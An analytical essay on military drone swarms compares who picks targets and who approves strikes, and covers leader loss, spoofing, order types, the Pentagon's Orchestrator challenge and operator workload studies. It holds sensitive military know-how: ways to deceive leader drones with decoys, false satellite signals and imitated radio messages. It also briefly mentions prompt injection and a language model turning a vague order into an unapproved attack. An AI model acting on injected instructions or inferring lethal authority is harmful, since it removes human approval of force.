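In a British test in Wales, two scout drones flew ahead of six others, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026). The drones picked the targets, and a human gave the go-ahead to strike.

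| Test or system | Who picked the target | Who authorised the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, according to the video's narrator | The leader drone | The narrator did not specify |
| Florida, according to Auterion | The operator | The operator |
| Hawaii, according to Kirkendall | The operator, on a drone's video | The operator |
| Ukraine, according to Cherevko | The scout drone, within a set area | The operator, apparently before the scout found the target |
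| Wales, according to RBC-Ukraine | The drones | A human, after the drones had picked the targets |

Every one of these systems lets one person command several drones, and the swarms are small. In *Auterion conducts live fire swarm drone strike test* (Biggs, 2026), Auterion's chief executive said the company had shown swarms of 22 drones with the US Marine Corps, but that the software to coordinate many groups for a commander did not yet exist. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* also describes current systems as one operator controlling many platforms, and argues that focusing on fully autonomous, collectively intelligent swarms means missing nearer-term gains.

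### Eight judgments or one

Whether followers rely on their leader's identification also changes how errors occur. Suppose software mistakes a civilian lorry for a gun 2% of the time, and eight drones are each about to attack something.

If each of the eight drones judges independently and is right 98% of the time, the chance that all eight are right is 0.98⁸, or about 85.1%, which leaves a 14.9% chance of at least one error. If all eight rely on a single judgment by the leader, the chance of an error falls to 2%, but any error makes all eight attack the wrong target.

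The expected number of wrong strikes is 0.16 with either independent judgments (8 × 0.02) or a single judgment (0.02 × 8).

| In 1,000 attacks by eight drones | Independent judgments | One judgment by the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with at least one wrong strike | About 149 | 20 |
| Attacks with exactly one wrong strike | About 139 | 0 |
| Attacks with eight wrong strikes | Practically none | 20 |
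| Total wrong strikes | 160 | 160 |

So a leader keeps the average accuracy of attacks the same but concentrates the same number of errors into fewer, much worse events. Whether that is better depends on how much harm the errors cause. Eight bombs on eight lorries on different days might do about as much harm as eight bombs on one convoy. But if the leader has mistaken a crowded shelter for an ammunition store, eight strikes on it could cause a catastrophe of a kind that scattered errors would hardly ever produce.

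The calculation assumes that every judgment has the same 2% error rate, that every drone attacks without checking further, and that the independent drones' errors are unrelated. It also assumes that the leader makes one judgment covering all eight strikes, for instance by classifying a whole group of vehicles as an artillery battery.

This result depends heavily on that last assumption. If the leader instead classified eight objects one at a time, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one error would again be 14.9%, even though one machine had made every decision. That chance rises with the number of separate judgments, and a leader reduces that number only if it applies one judgment to several followers.

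Real drones without a leader probably also share many of their errors. If they run the same recognition software, as is likely when a military buys them as a set, an unusual kind of netting could fool all of them at once. Suppose half of the 2% comes from such shared flaws, which make all eight drones wrong together, and the rest is independent. The chance of at least one wrong strike is then about 8.7%, and all eight are wrong in 1% of attacks even without a leader.

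Separate judgments are more useful if the software compares them. If each follower checks the target with its own camera and attacks only when its result matches the leader's, a wrong strike requires two errors. If these errors are independent, the expected number of wrong strikes falls from 0.16 to 0.0032. However, followers will sometimes turn away from real guns. Shared flaws would also weaken the check considerably, so it works best when the followers use different sensors or different software from the leader's.

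However, a person can review one judgment more easily than several. An operator with one minute can spend all of it on the leader's identification, or seven and a half seconds on each of eight separate identifications. This is probably the best argument for letting a leader identify targets, but it holds only if someone reviews the identification before the followers attack.

### Losing the leader

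A swarm can lose its leader in mid-attack to enemy fire, a flat battery or a broken radio. The effect on the followers depends on which jobs the leader had.

Losing a formation leader is mostly a navigation problem. If the followers kept applying the formation rule to the last position they received, they would close in on a place the leader had left, so designers have to add another behaviour. In ArduPilot's system, drones in a sub-group operate independently of the leader above their own, which should limit the damage. Page (2024), in *Biologically Inspired Swarm Dynamic Target Tracking and Obstacle Avoidance*, considers leader-follower formations inherently weak against losses and proposes a swarm without fixed positions. Each drone predicts where the target is going, and the software combines the predictions. Page tested this only in simulation, but the criticism of fixed formations follows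 from the formation rule itself.

If only the leader had a camera good enough to identify targets, the swarm can't find new ones without it, though followers that already have targets might still attack them. If the leader was assigning targets, some guns may go unassigned. Followers that were waiting for its signal to attack may circle until their software aborts the attack or falls back on a timer to start it. A timer would be worrying, since the leader may have been withholding the signal because something had gone wrong.

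The swarm can also make another drone its leader. Forces News reports that Swarmer's drones can switch roles if one fails or loses power. Neither Auterion's press release nor the official's account to DefenseScoop covers what the three followers in Florida would have done without their leader.

### Does the operator's approval pass to the new leader?

In the test case, there is a good argument that the operator's approval still holds after a new drone takes over as leader. The operator approved eight guns as targets, inside a certain area, for 30 minutes. Those terms don't refer to the leader, and they don't change because a different drone is now doing the calculations. Similarly, an order to a platoon does not lapse when the lieutenant dies and a sergeant takes over. The comparison is limited, because the sergeant can reconsider the order in light of what is happening, while the new leader's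 software can only apply it.

The argument is weaker if the operator was relying on something about the old leader. Suppose the order was to attack whatever the leader recognised as artillery, and the army had tested the recognition software with the leader's thermal camera. The operator's approval was then partly a judgment that this drone was reliable. If a follower with a cheap daylight camera takes over, the same order becomes a different and riskier plan. It seems more reasonable to say that the operator never approved that plan than that the approval carried over.

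Succession also creates a practical problem, because the new leader may have outdated information. Suppose that at minute 11 the operator learns that a family is sheltering beside gun 4 and cancels that target. The leader receives the message, but enemy fire destroys the leader before it can tell the followers. The link to the operator fails at minute 12. The new leader still has all eight guns on its list and the operator cannot correct it, so the swarm will attack gun 4 even though the operator has withdrawn approval.

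Designers can reduce this risk by having the operator's console send each cancellation to every drone and show which drones have confirmed it. The software could also let a successor keep or narrow the list of targets but never extend it, and could drop any order that depends on a sensor the successor lacks. Approval would then pass to the new leader only if it had the same targets and limits as the old one and could identify those targets at least as well. Under this rule, some swarms would have to stop attacking when they lost their leader, even if the remaining followers could still fly.

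### A leader with false information

An enemy may gain more by deceiving a leader drone than by destroying it, because the followers will keep acting on what it sends. The obvious method is to use decoys, such as dummy guns, or to disguise real guns. The 2% error rate in the calculation above was an average, and an enemy who does this is trying to create the conditions in which the software fails. A leader with a low error rate in testing could have a far higher one against a prepared enemy, and every follower that relied on it would be wrong at the same time.

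False position data can do similar damage without fooling the camera. Liu and colleagues describe how a drone calculates an object's location from the object's place in the image, the angle of the camera, and the drone's own position and attitude. If someone feeds the leader a false satellite signal that shifts its calculated position 200 metres east, it will also place every target 200 metres too far east. It would then send all eight followers to the wrong places, even though it had recognised all eight guns correctly.

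A false position could also take the whole formation outside the permitted box. The formation error would not show the problem, because the followers would still be keeping their offsets. An enemy who imitated the leader's radio messages could mislead the followers without interfering with the leader itself.

Followers are harder to mislead if each one checks the limits for itself. A follower could carry its own copy of the box, the time limit and the target list, work out its position from more than one source, and break off its dive if its camera shows that the target is not a gun. These checks add expense and weight, and cheap followers are one of the main reasons to have a leader. A follower without these checks will attack wherever the leader sends it, including places the operator has ruled out.

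## Orders to the whole swarm and approval of each strike

The operator in the test case gave a fairly narrow order, covering only eight particular guns. The operator could also have chosen a single gun, told the swarm to attack any artillery it found, or asked for the shelling to stop and let software decide how. Each of these is one order to the whole swarm, but they leave very different amounts of the targeting to software.

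| Type of order | What the person has decided | What the swarm still decides | How it could read in the test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object order: strike this object | The object | Which drone attacks, and by what route | "Destroy the gun at the north end of the tree line." |
| List order: strike these objects | Every object the swarm may attack | Which drone takes which gun, in what sequence, and which guns to leave if drones run short | "Destroy these eight guns." |
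| Class order: strike this kind of object, here, until then | A description, an area and a period | Which objects fit the description, and which of them to attack | "Destroy any artillery in the box in the next 30 minutes." |
| Effect order: achieve this result | The result | What kinds of object to attack, and perhaps whether to attack at all | "Keep the battery from firing for the next 30 minutes." |

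The largest step on this scale is from a list order to a class order, because from there on software decides which objects are at risk. Suppose 50 civilian trucks enter the box after minute 12. Under the list order, they are in danger mainly if they drive close to one of the eight guns. Under the class order, the software also checks whether each truck is artillery. If it mistakes a truck for a gun 2% of the time, it will on average add one truck to its targets. The chance that it adds at least one is about 64%, assuming independent errors.

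Limits on area and time therefore matter much more in a class order than in a list order. If the trucks are spread evenly, halving the permitted area halves the number that the software can mistake for guns. Halving the area has little effect on a list order against guns that don't move.

An effect order also leaves open what kind of target to attack. The swarm could keep the battery from firing by destroying the guns, the ammunition lorries or the post that directs the fire. It might also circle overhead until the crews took cover, so a more open order doesn't always lead to more violence. But a person who gives only the effect order hasn't considered whether an ammunition lorry with a civilian driver is an acceptable target, and the software will have to classify it.

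### Approval as a separate choice

A person can give a swarm a broad order and still approve every strike. The order "Find any artillery in the box, and ask before attacking" lets the drones search for a whole class of targets, but they need the operator's approval before each attack. If the software picks out a truck by mistake, the operator can reject it.

In the test case, the operator makes one decision about eight guns from an image that is ten minutes old. Approving each strike separately would require up to eight decisions, each from a newer image, and would give the operator a chance to notice a family that had just arrived beside gun 4. However, the operator could choose only among objects the software had found, and could not approve any strikes after the link failed at minute 12.

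A narrow order without later approval doesn't obviously give a person more authority than an open order with it. The narrow order protects objects that aren't on the list, while later approval protects against changes around the listed objects. A designer can combine the two by having the operator list the guns before launch and confirm each one before the dive. This takes time, and one person may not be able to make eight good decisions in quick succession.

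UNIDIR's 2020 account sorts swarm commands by form. A person can give low-level commands, give a high-level command and let the drones make the lower-level decisions, send the drones a specific plan, or tell them to run a behaviour from a pre-programmed library. In every case, the swarm is subject to limits, such as where and when it may operate, which can change its behaviour indirectly by changing what it encounters.

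Commands of the same kind can leave different amounts of the targeting to the swarm. "Destroy these eight guns" and "destroy any artillery" are both high-level commands, but only the first names specific targets. Similarly, a person could direct a pre-programmed attack behaviour at one gun or at everything the camera recognises as a gun. One would need to see the target description that went with the command to know what the person decided.

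UNIDIR also considered direct control of each unit counterproductive and most likely impossible in general, and thought that human involvement should focus increasingly on the swarm as a whole. This is convincing for steering, since nobody can fly a hundred drones at once, but less convincing for approving force, because such a swarm may attack only three targets in an hour and a person could look at all three.

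### Where real programmes stand

In 2020, none of the military projects UNIDIR listed were in operational use. Some swarm software has since been used on the battlefield, but the evidence about the orders people give it is uneven.

| System | Likely type of order | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Swarmer's software, Ukraine | Class order for the search, with a person confirming the target | In combat use |
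| Scaleout's software, Sweden | Class order, with no approval of the particular target | Demonstrated on one drone |
| Saab's and Thales's swarm software | Unclear | Announced or demonstrated by the makers |
| Atlas, China | Possibly a class order, with approval unclear | Demonstrated by the developer |
| Harpy, Israel | Class order against radars | In service since the 1990s, but as a single munition |
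| Orchestrator, United States | Potentially any type | In development |

Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe Ukrainian practice as dividing the work between software and an operator. The software works out which drone is best placed to continue a mission, given its location, payload and chances of survival. The operator assesses what the drones have found, confirms the target and decides whether to attack. Their description supports the account in *Drone Swarms Go to War* but is harder to reconcile with Cherevko's summary, in which the operator's command seems to come before the search.

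Fink and Westlake write as developers of such systems, so they have a reason to emphasise the operator's role. They report that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. The figure is good evidence of wide use, but it doesn't separate swarm missions from single-drone missions or show how often an operator rejected a target.

The Swedish test left more of the choice of target to the drone. In January 2026, a small drone over a snowy test range found several objects, rated an armoured engineering vehicle the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechRadar's reporting. People set the mission's parameters and pressed a button to start it. They kept a pilot on standby but did not use one. The drone relied on a map drawn by a human, according to the headline of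 TechRadar's own report, Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026).

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes the company's own targeting software. The software uses a camera and a small onboard computer to look for missile-launching vehicles, command vehicles and radar vehicles. It estimates each object's position from its apparent size and the known dimensions of its type. It then scores the objects by criteria that users can configure and sends the drone after the one with the highest score. If the target disappears from view, the drone flies to the target's last known position and searches again. The software keeps updating the ranking, so the drone can switch to a new target without human approval.

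The weights in the scoring formula can determine which vehicle the drone attacks. A formula might, for example, combine the military value of a target's type with the software's confidence that it has recognised the type correctly.

| | Value | Confidence | Score if value counts for 60% | Score if value counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar vehicle | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Command vehicle | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

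The drone attacks the radar vehicle under the first weighting, though its identification is much less certain, and the command vehicle under the second. Whoever sets the weights decides how much risk of a mistake to accept for a target of greater military value, probably without knowing which vehicles the drone will encounter.

The meaning of a class can also change between missions. Scaleout's system lets ground stations retrain the recognition software on what their units have seen and share the improvements with other units. This should make the software more accurate, but an operator who authorises attacks on "radar vehicles" on Monday and again on Friday may be authorising attacks on slightly different sets of objects.

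Some details of the Swedish test are inconsistent. Scaleout describes a flight without a network connection, while InternetUA reports a continuous connection throughout the exercise. Both could be true if a link existed but the software didn't use it, in which case the standby pilot might have been able to intervene. The engineering vehicle is not one of Scaleout's three target types, so it may have stood in for one. Scaleout identifies the drone as the Airolit S1, while InternetUA identifies it as BAE Systems' ALMA, so they may be describing different flights.

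The term "NATO-backed" also needs qualifying. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* reports that NATO's DIANA accelerator, which supports young technology companies, chose Scaleout as one of its innovators for 2025, but this does not mean that NATO ordered the weapon. Scaleout tested the whole chain on a single drone and says the next step is coordination within a swarm, where drones would divide search areas and pass targets to one another. If a leader drone ran this software, the software's ranking of targets could become the followers' target list.

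A single drone may already have carried out something like a class order in combat. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators recovered readable object-recognition software from the wreckage, along with a computer module from the same Nvidia family that Scaleout used. If the report is right, whoever wrote or configured that code in effect gave that order.

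Makers often describe a swarm by how many drones one person can command, but that number is little help in placing the swarm on the scale. Saab and the Swedish armed forces announced software in January 2025 that is meant to let soldiers control up to 100 drones at once. A hundred drones could attack a hundred listed objects or anything they recognised. The Chinese claims of 96 and 200 drones per person leave the same uncertainty. Thales, which presented a swarm system called COHESION in October 2024, has said that operators keep the critical decisions, but "critical" could mean approving each target or only starting the attack.

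For China, the Atlas footage is more informative than the numbers. In it, the swarm apparently identified its own target, which would fit a class order. UNIDIR also lists a Chinese swarm of 56 boats, but under surveillance and perimeter protection rather than attack.

Israel's Harpy shows that class orders are much older than swarms. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles while it looks for a target, and it finds and attacks radar transmitters by itself. Radars are an unusually convenient class because their transmissions reveal their location. Israeli forces have also used drones as decoys in Syria, but UNIDIR notes that nobody described these as swarms. Robotics Press' *Drone Swarm Technology*, an anonymous and rather weak source, reports that the Israeli company Elbit's Legion-X has coordinated more than ten drones in military exercises. Even if correct, this doesn't establish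 who chose the targets.

### The Orchestrator challenge

The United States wants software that could carry orders from anywhere on this scale. On 13 January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, opened a $100 million prize challenge with the Navy and the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. They asked companies for an "orchestrator" that would turn a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles (DIU, 2026). Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, who led the warfare group, wanted people to give orders in "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". In the same statement, he called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why.

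The software had less to do in earlier American events. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* describes a Navy exercise in which about a dozen boats performed very simple manoeuvres, and another, LOCUST, in which the drones followed choreographed manoeuvres.

An orchestrator would probably work in four stages:

1. Speech recognition turns the spoken order into text.
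2. A language model turns the text into a structured task, with entries for the vehicles, the object or area, the action, the time and any limits.
3. Planning software divides the task into jobs and assigns them to vehicles.
4. The vehicles carry out the jobs and send back reports, which the orchestrator summarises for the operator.

The planning stage resembles the auctions and leader assignments that swarms already use. The new element is the language model, which the operator relies on to turn a spoken order into a form that a machine can use. An order given by selecting a target on a screen is already in that form.

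The sample orders made public so far are mostly about movement. Breaking Defense quotes an order for the software to "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left". Strachan's *Team Players* includes a DIU example in which the vehicles must follow a ship at twenty kilometres while avoiding its radar. Strachan also imagines an underwater encounter in which a watch officer recognises an intruder from its silhouette, gets a second opinion from an AI system, and orders "Strike XRAY" with an authorisation code. That is an object order, and the officer leaves open only which underwater drone carries it out.

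ThePrint's *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, describes five phases of the challenge, which begin with software alone and move on to live vehicles. The later phases come closer to weapons, with "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". These phrases don't specify whether a person would approve each target.

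The contest has no public results yet. Bloomberg had described it as lasting six months. But on 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, the Pentagon said only that it would publish the results when the challenge was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

### How interpretation can choose a target

Another sample order in the guidance that Breaking Defense quotes tells vehicles to hold position and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A human subordinate would probably know from the briefing what counts as a threat and what the vehicles should do if one crosses the line. Software has to fill in both details before it can act.

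"A threat" could mean a vehicle that the software has identified as enemy armour, any military vehicle that isn't known to be friendly, or any vehicle at all that isn't known to be friendly. The vehicles could respond by alerting the operator, following the intruder or attacking it. The order therefore has nine possible readings.

Suppose that Line Bravo is the edge of the box in the test case and that the eight followers are waiting nearby when the civilian trucks arrive. Under six of the nine readings, the followers attack nothing. Under two more, they attack only vehicles that the software classifies as military, so the trucks are safe unless it makes a recognition error. Under the last reading, "a threat" is any vehicle not known to be friendly and the response is to attack, so the followers attack the trucks even without a recognition error.

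The operator has said the same words in every case. If the language model uses the last reading, it turns an order to wait into a class order against vehicles, a class that no one has approved. Testing the recognition software wouldn't reveal this mistake, because it happened earlier, when the model translated the sentence.

Strachan expects this kind of trouble because language models tend to fill gaps and make assumptions, and a small difference in phrasing can change what an order means. An enemy might also use prompt injection, slipping instructions into material that the model reads. Strachan concludes that people must make any delegation of authority explicit, limited and reversible, and that the software must not infer it.

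A designer could enforce much of that in the structured task. If the operator hasn't named an action, the entry could default to "report and wait", and the software could accept "attack" only when the operator has used an explicit word for it and specified the target. Before acting, the orchestrator could also confirm the task by showing the operator on a map which vehicles now in view would count as threats and what the drones would do to each. Repeating "respond to threats crossing Line Bravo" would be useless because it leaves both of those points open.

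Such checks slow operations, and Breaking Defense describes the technical aim as software that adapts its plan to new information without stopping to get new instructions from the human. That seems reasonable when the route changes, but when the target changes, the pause is the operator's chance to notice that the software has made a mistake.

### What the AI companies ruled out

Several AI companies distinguished between translating orders and choosing targets. OpenAI partnered with two defence companies that the Pentagon selected. According to two people quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), its technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions. OpenAI's role did not include operating the swarm, integrating weapons or authority over targeting. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition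 for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that some defence officials wanted a similar limit on generative AI in general.

Anthropic also applied, but the Pentagon did not select it. ThePrint, citing unnamed people, describes a proposal to use the company's Claude model to translate a commander's intent and coordinate the drones, but not to target autonomously or make decisions about weapons. Anthropic opposes "fully autonomous weapons", and one person said the company thought the project was consistent with that position because a human could still monitor the system and stop it. The power to stop a swarm is weaker than the power to approve its targets, because it works only if the person notices a mistake in time.

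Google's bid succeeded, but the company withdrew on 11 February 2026. UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, another republished Bloomberg report, describes records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review, although Google officially cited a lack of resources. A spokesperson said the company had decided "not to pursue a bid", even though it had already bid and won a place. The Pentagon also picked SpaceX, xAI and Palantir, and neither republished report mentions comparable limits on their work.

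The line between translation and targeting is clear enough when the operator says "destroy gun 5" and a person has already marked gun 5 on the map, because the model has almost nothing to decide. It is much less clear for class and effect orders, as the Line Bravo example shows. A company could honestly say that its model had no authority over targets even though how the model interpreted "threat" determined which vehicles the drones attacked. To enforce the exclusion, the contract or the software would also have to restrict which orders the model may translate without a person checking the result.

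### Does the commanding software make the lethal decision?

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that lethal decisions are made in the software that commands a drone or munition, while debates about autonomous weapons focus on the drone or munition itself. This software can combine sensor feeds, assign targets and determine when to strike. Bondar and Mande want the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that directs other weapons.

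The test case shows why this argument is serious. Suppose the operator gives the effect order "keep the battery from firing", and an orchestrator turns it into a list of four guns, three ammunition lorries and a command post, then sends one follower to each. An inspector who tested a follower by itself would find that it attacks only the object it is assigned, much like a guided missile. Every follower could pass, even though no person had chosen any of the eight objects. The inspector would have to examine the orchestrator to find where the choice was made.

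The argument is weaker where a person approves every target. No drone attacks until an operator has picked or confirmed the target in the Ukrainian practice that Fink and Westlake describe, or in Auterion's account of the Florida test. Bondar and Mande themselves say a typical Ukrainian or Russian drone strike involves three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage. They predict that software will soon select and engage targets without an operator.

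Software in these systems can still have a large influence on target selection. If it finds 50 possible targets and displays the ten with the highest scores, the operator can reject any of the ten but can't choose one of the other 40. Under Bondar and Mande's proposed definition, such software would not be an autonomous weapon as long as it could not engage anything without the operator. But they also write that the US rules should cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which would include the display software and probably much of the military's mapping and intelligence software. Testing all this software may be sensible, but calling it all an autonomous weapon would hide the difference between recommending a target and attacking one.

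The claim about location is also too general. In the Swedish test, the software that chose the vehicle was on board the drone, and Harpy's targeting software is also on board. Bondar and Mande's proposed definition covers both cases because it includes agents inside a munition, so it is better than the slogan about the thing that flies. Under a class order, the decisive software is the software that decides an object is artillery, and it could be in the leader drone, in each follower or in an orchestrator on the ground.

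## How many drones one person can supervise

A person can send out a hundred drones with a single order, but approving their strikes takes longer because the person has to look at each target. Researchers call the number of machines one person can handle at once the *fan-out*. The standard estimate uses neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a person can leave a machine alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with the machine when it requires attention.

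fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a drone can work alone for 60 seconds and each interaction takes 15 seconds, the operator can attend to four other drones before the first needs attention again, so the fan-out is five.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) traces the measure to Olsen and Goodrich, who proposed it in 2003. It also cites a 2009 finding that one operator can command eight to twelve robots at once. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) summarises an experiment by Olsen and Wood in which people assigned goals to simulated robots searching an area. Adding robots beyond about eight brought diminishing returns.

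These numbers don't transfer well to other tasks. Olsen and Wood suspected that the plateau depended heavily on what the robots were doing. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, consider it impractical to set a universal limit.

An easy way to raise fan-out is to let one command cover several drones. If a 15-second order directs a squad of eight drones, and the squad then works for 60 seconds without further orders, one operator can run five squads, or 40 drones. Group commands help less when the machines depend closely on one another. In an example from Taranta and colleagues, two vehicles push a box by its corners, and the operator has to keep switching between them to keep the box straight. Group commands also don't help an operator who has to approve each strike separately.

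### Eight approval requests in 40 seconds

The fan-out formula uses averages, so it can badly overstate how many strikes a person can supervise. Suppose each follower in the test case needs one 15-second approval at some point in the 30 minutes. By the formula, one operator could handle 120 followers, because 30 minutes contains 120 periods of 15 seconds.

Suppose the requests from all eight followers arrive within 40 seconds, and each follower must dive or break off by the end of that time. The operator can fully review at most two requests and will be 10 seconds into the third when time runs out.

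Requests are likely to bunch like this whenever a swarm is meant to attack all at once. If the leader drone spaced the attacks 15 seconds apart, the operator would have time to review each one, but the defenders would also have time to shoot at each drone. Even if the eight requests arrived at random times over the 30 minutes, there would be about a 38% chance that at least one arrived during the review of an earlier one, although the reviews would take only two minutes in total.

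The software also needs a rule for what the followers do when nobody answers a request. They could circle, break off or attack anyway. To compare these rules, assume as before that the leader misidentifies 2% of objects, and here that it judges each one separately. Assume also that a full 15-second review catches 90% of its mistakes and a five-second glance catches 30%. These two catch rates are invented, but their exact values don't affect the comparison much.

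| What happens to the eight requests | Wrong strikes in 1,000 attacks by eight drones |
|---|---|
| All eight followers attack without review | 160 |
| The operator glances at each for five seconds | 112 |
| The operator reviews two fully, and the other six attack anyway | 124 |
| The operator reviews two fully, and the other six break off | 4 |
| The followers circle until the operator has reviewed all eight fully | 16 |

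Glancing at every request removes less than a third of the mistakes, though the records would list a person's approval for every strike. The rule for unanswered requests makes a much bigger difference. Breaking off is the safest rule for civilians, but it usually leaves six real guns firing. Circling lets the operator review every target properly, but it means two minutes of exposure to enemy fire, and the operator will need fresh images for the later reviews.

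### One commander and a hundred robots

In DARPA's OFFSET programme, two teams built much larger swarms of small drones and ground robots and tried them outdoors at US Army urban training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) is a study of the two people who took turns commanding one team's swarm at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

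The commander had to gather information around the buildings of a mock town, use it to find a high-value target, and secure the target. A virtual-reality headset displayed a model of the town. The commander launched a prepared mission plan and then chose "tactics", such as surveying the outside of a building, and the software could pick the vehicles. In a statement from Oregon State University, Adams compared the job to that of a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

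Adams and colleagues, who answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, collected data over 12 shifts, four of them with simulated vehicles only. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, as well as the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software turned these readings into a workload estimate from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted any estimate of 60 or more as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3.1%) met that threshold.

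That answer is fair for the task studied, but the evidence is narrower than the title suggests. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers had to estimate visual workload from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. On 16 November, one commander deployed 103 different vehicles over a shift, but the team had only 91 real vehicles that day, so at least 12 were simulated.

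The average also hides short bursts of overload. During the first 35 minutes of that shift, with important visitors watching, 16% of the estimates were in the overload range, compared with under 5% afterwards. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It came the next day, when the commander was struggling with a failing radio network and the team had restarted the system with just 30 simulated vehicles. So a malfunction could be harder on the commander than a large swarm. One commander recalled "flying blind" while issuing orders with position reports at least half a minute late.

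Automatic allocation seems to have mattered a great deal. When the software could not reliably keep real and simulated vehicles apart, one commander had to pick vehicles individually, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. The commander described feeling "red lined" at those times and unable to attend to anything at a higher level.

Running these swarms also took more than one person. Taranta and colleagues, who built the other team's system, report that one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. That user was the operator, who turned objectives set by a separate commander into orders. An engineer monitored the network and the vehicles, and field staff deployed and maintained the swarm.

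The exercise did not test lethal decisions. Printed tags stood in for enemy fighters, non-combatants and explosive devices. When a vehicle's camera read a tag, software looked up its meaning in a table and displayed the matching icon, so nobody had to judge from an unclear image whether a person was a fighter or a civilian. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that software for recognising real objects might make more errors and so increase the commander's workload.

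They had also tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use for the outdoor tasks, because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. An operator who had to approve strikes from video would have depended on the part of the system that worked worst.

### What operators stop noticing

More recent work has measured what people know about the drones they supervise. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six experienced drone pilots supervise simulated drones inspecting five buildings. Each pilot completed seven-minute missions with 5, 10 and 15 drones, in varying order. Three times in each mission, the researchers paused the simulation, hid the display and asked questions, such as how many drones had stopped and why.

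| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (maximum 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (maximum 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload, as rated by the pilots (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | about 482 |

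As the fleet grew from 5 to 15 drones, its total output more than doubled, but the pilots' knowledge of the individual drones fell sharply, mostly between 5 and 10. The choice between 5 and 15 therefore depends on whether output matters more than the pilot knowing what each drone is doing. One licensed pilot said that 5 would be comfortable in the real world, 10 would be pushing it, and 15 was only for a simulator.

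Six pilots is a small sample, and their scores varied widely. Larger fleets also had more satellite-navigation faults, so the pilots had more problems to handle as well as more drones. But the drop in awareness is big enough to take seriously, and it doesn't contradict the OFFSET results, because Adams and colleagues measured how hard the commanders were working and did not stop the exercise to ask them what particular vehicles were doing. One person could probably keep a hundred robots busy without being able to say what most of them were doing.

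With larger fleets, the pilots increasingly left the drones alone until an alert appeared. This is a sensible way to handle flat batteries and lost satellite signals, which software can detect, but it is much less suitable for targeting. If a drone's software misidentifies a truck as a gun with high confidence, it will not raise an alert, because it has not detected a problem.

Hunt and colleagues tested how sudden changes in swarm size affect workload and accuracy. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 coloured drones flying across a screen. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload. When the swarm shrank by two drones from one clip to the next, people tended to report at least as much workload as when it had been the smaller size all along. Accuracy fell after the swarm grew by eight or more drones and improved somewhat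 after it shrank by at least that many.

An operator who suddenly takes over a colleague's eight drones may therefore do worse than someone who has supervised the same total from the start. The task was very simple, however, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could often report a missing drone automatically. Their experiment tested how well people keep track of moving objects, which is a small part of supervising a swarm.

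### Steering through one leader or several

From 2012 to 2015, Phillip Walker, Katia Sycara and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University published a series of studies on how people steer swarms, including several on leader drones that set the direction for the rest.

*Human Control of Leader-Based Swarms* (Walker, Amraii and colleagues, 2013) compared two ways for a leader's movement to spread through a swarm. Under "flooding", each robot copies the speed and direction of the leader, or of the first neighbour that has already copied it. Under "consensus", each robot matches the average speed and direction of all the neighbours it senses.

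Suppose a follower senses the leader and three other drones, all flying north at the same speed, and the operator turns the leader east. The follower turns east at once under flooding. Under consensus, it averages the leader's eastward course with the three northward ones, so it turns only about 18 degrees at first, then further as its neighbours turn east too.

Flooding was significantly more effective, but consensus kept the swarm together better. *Explicit vs. Tacit Leadership in Influencing the Behavior of Swarms* (Amraii, Walker and colleagues, 2014) found the same trade-off when people moved a swarm between goal points. Flooding would presumably also spread an operator's steering mistake faster.

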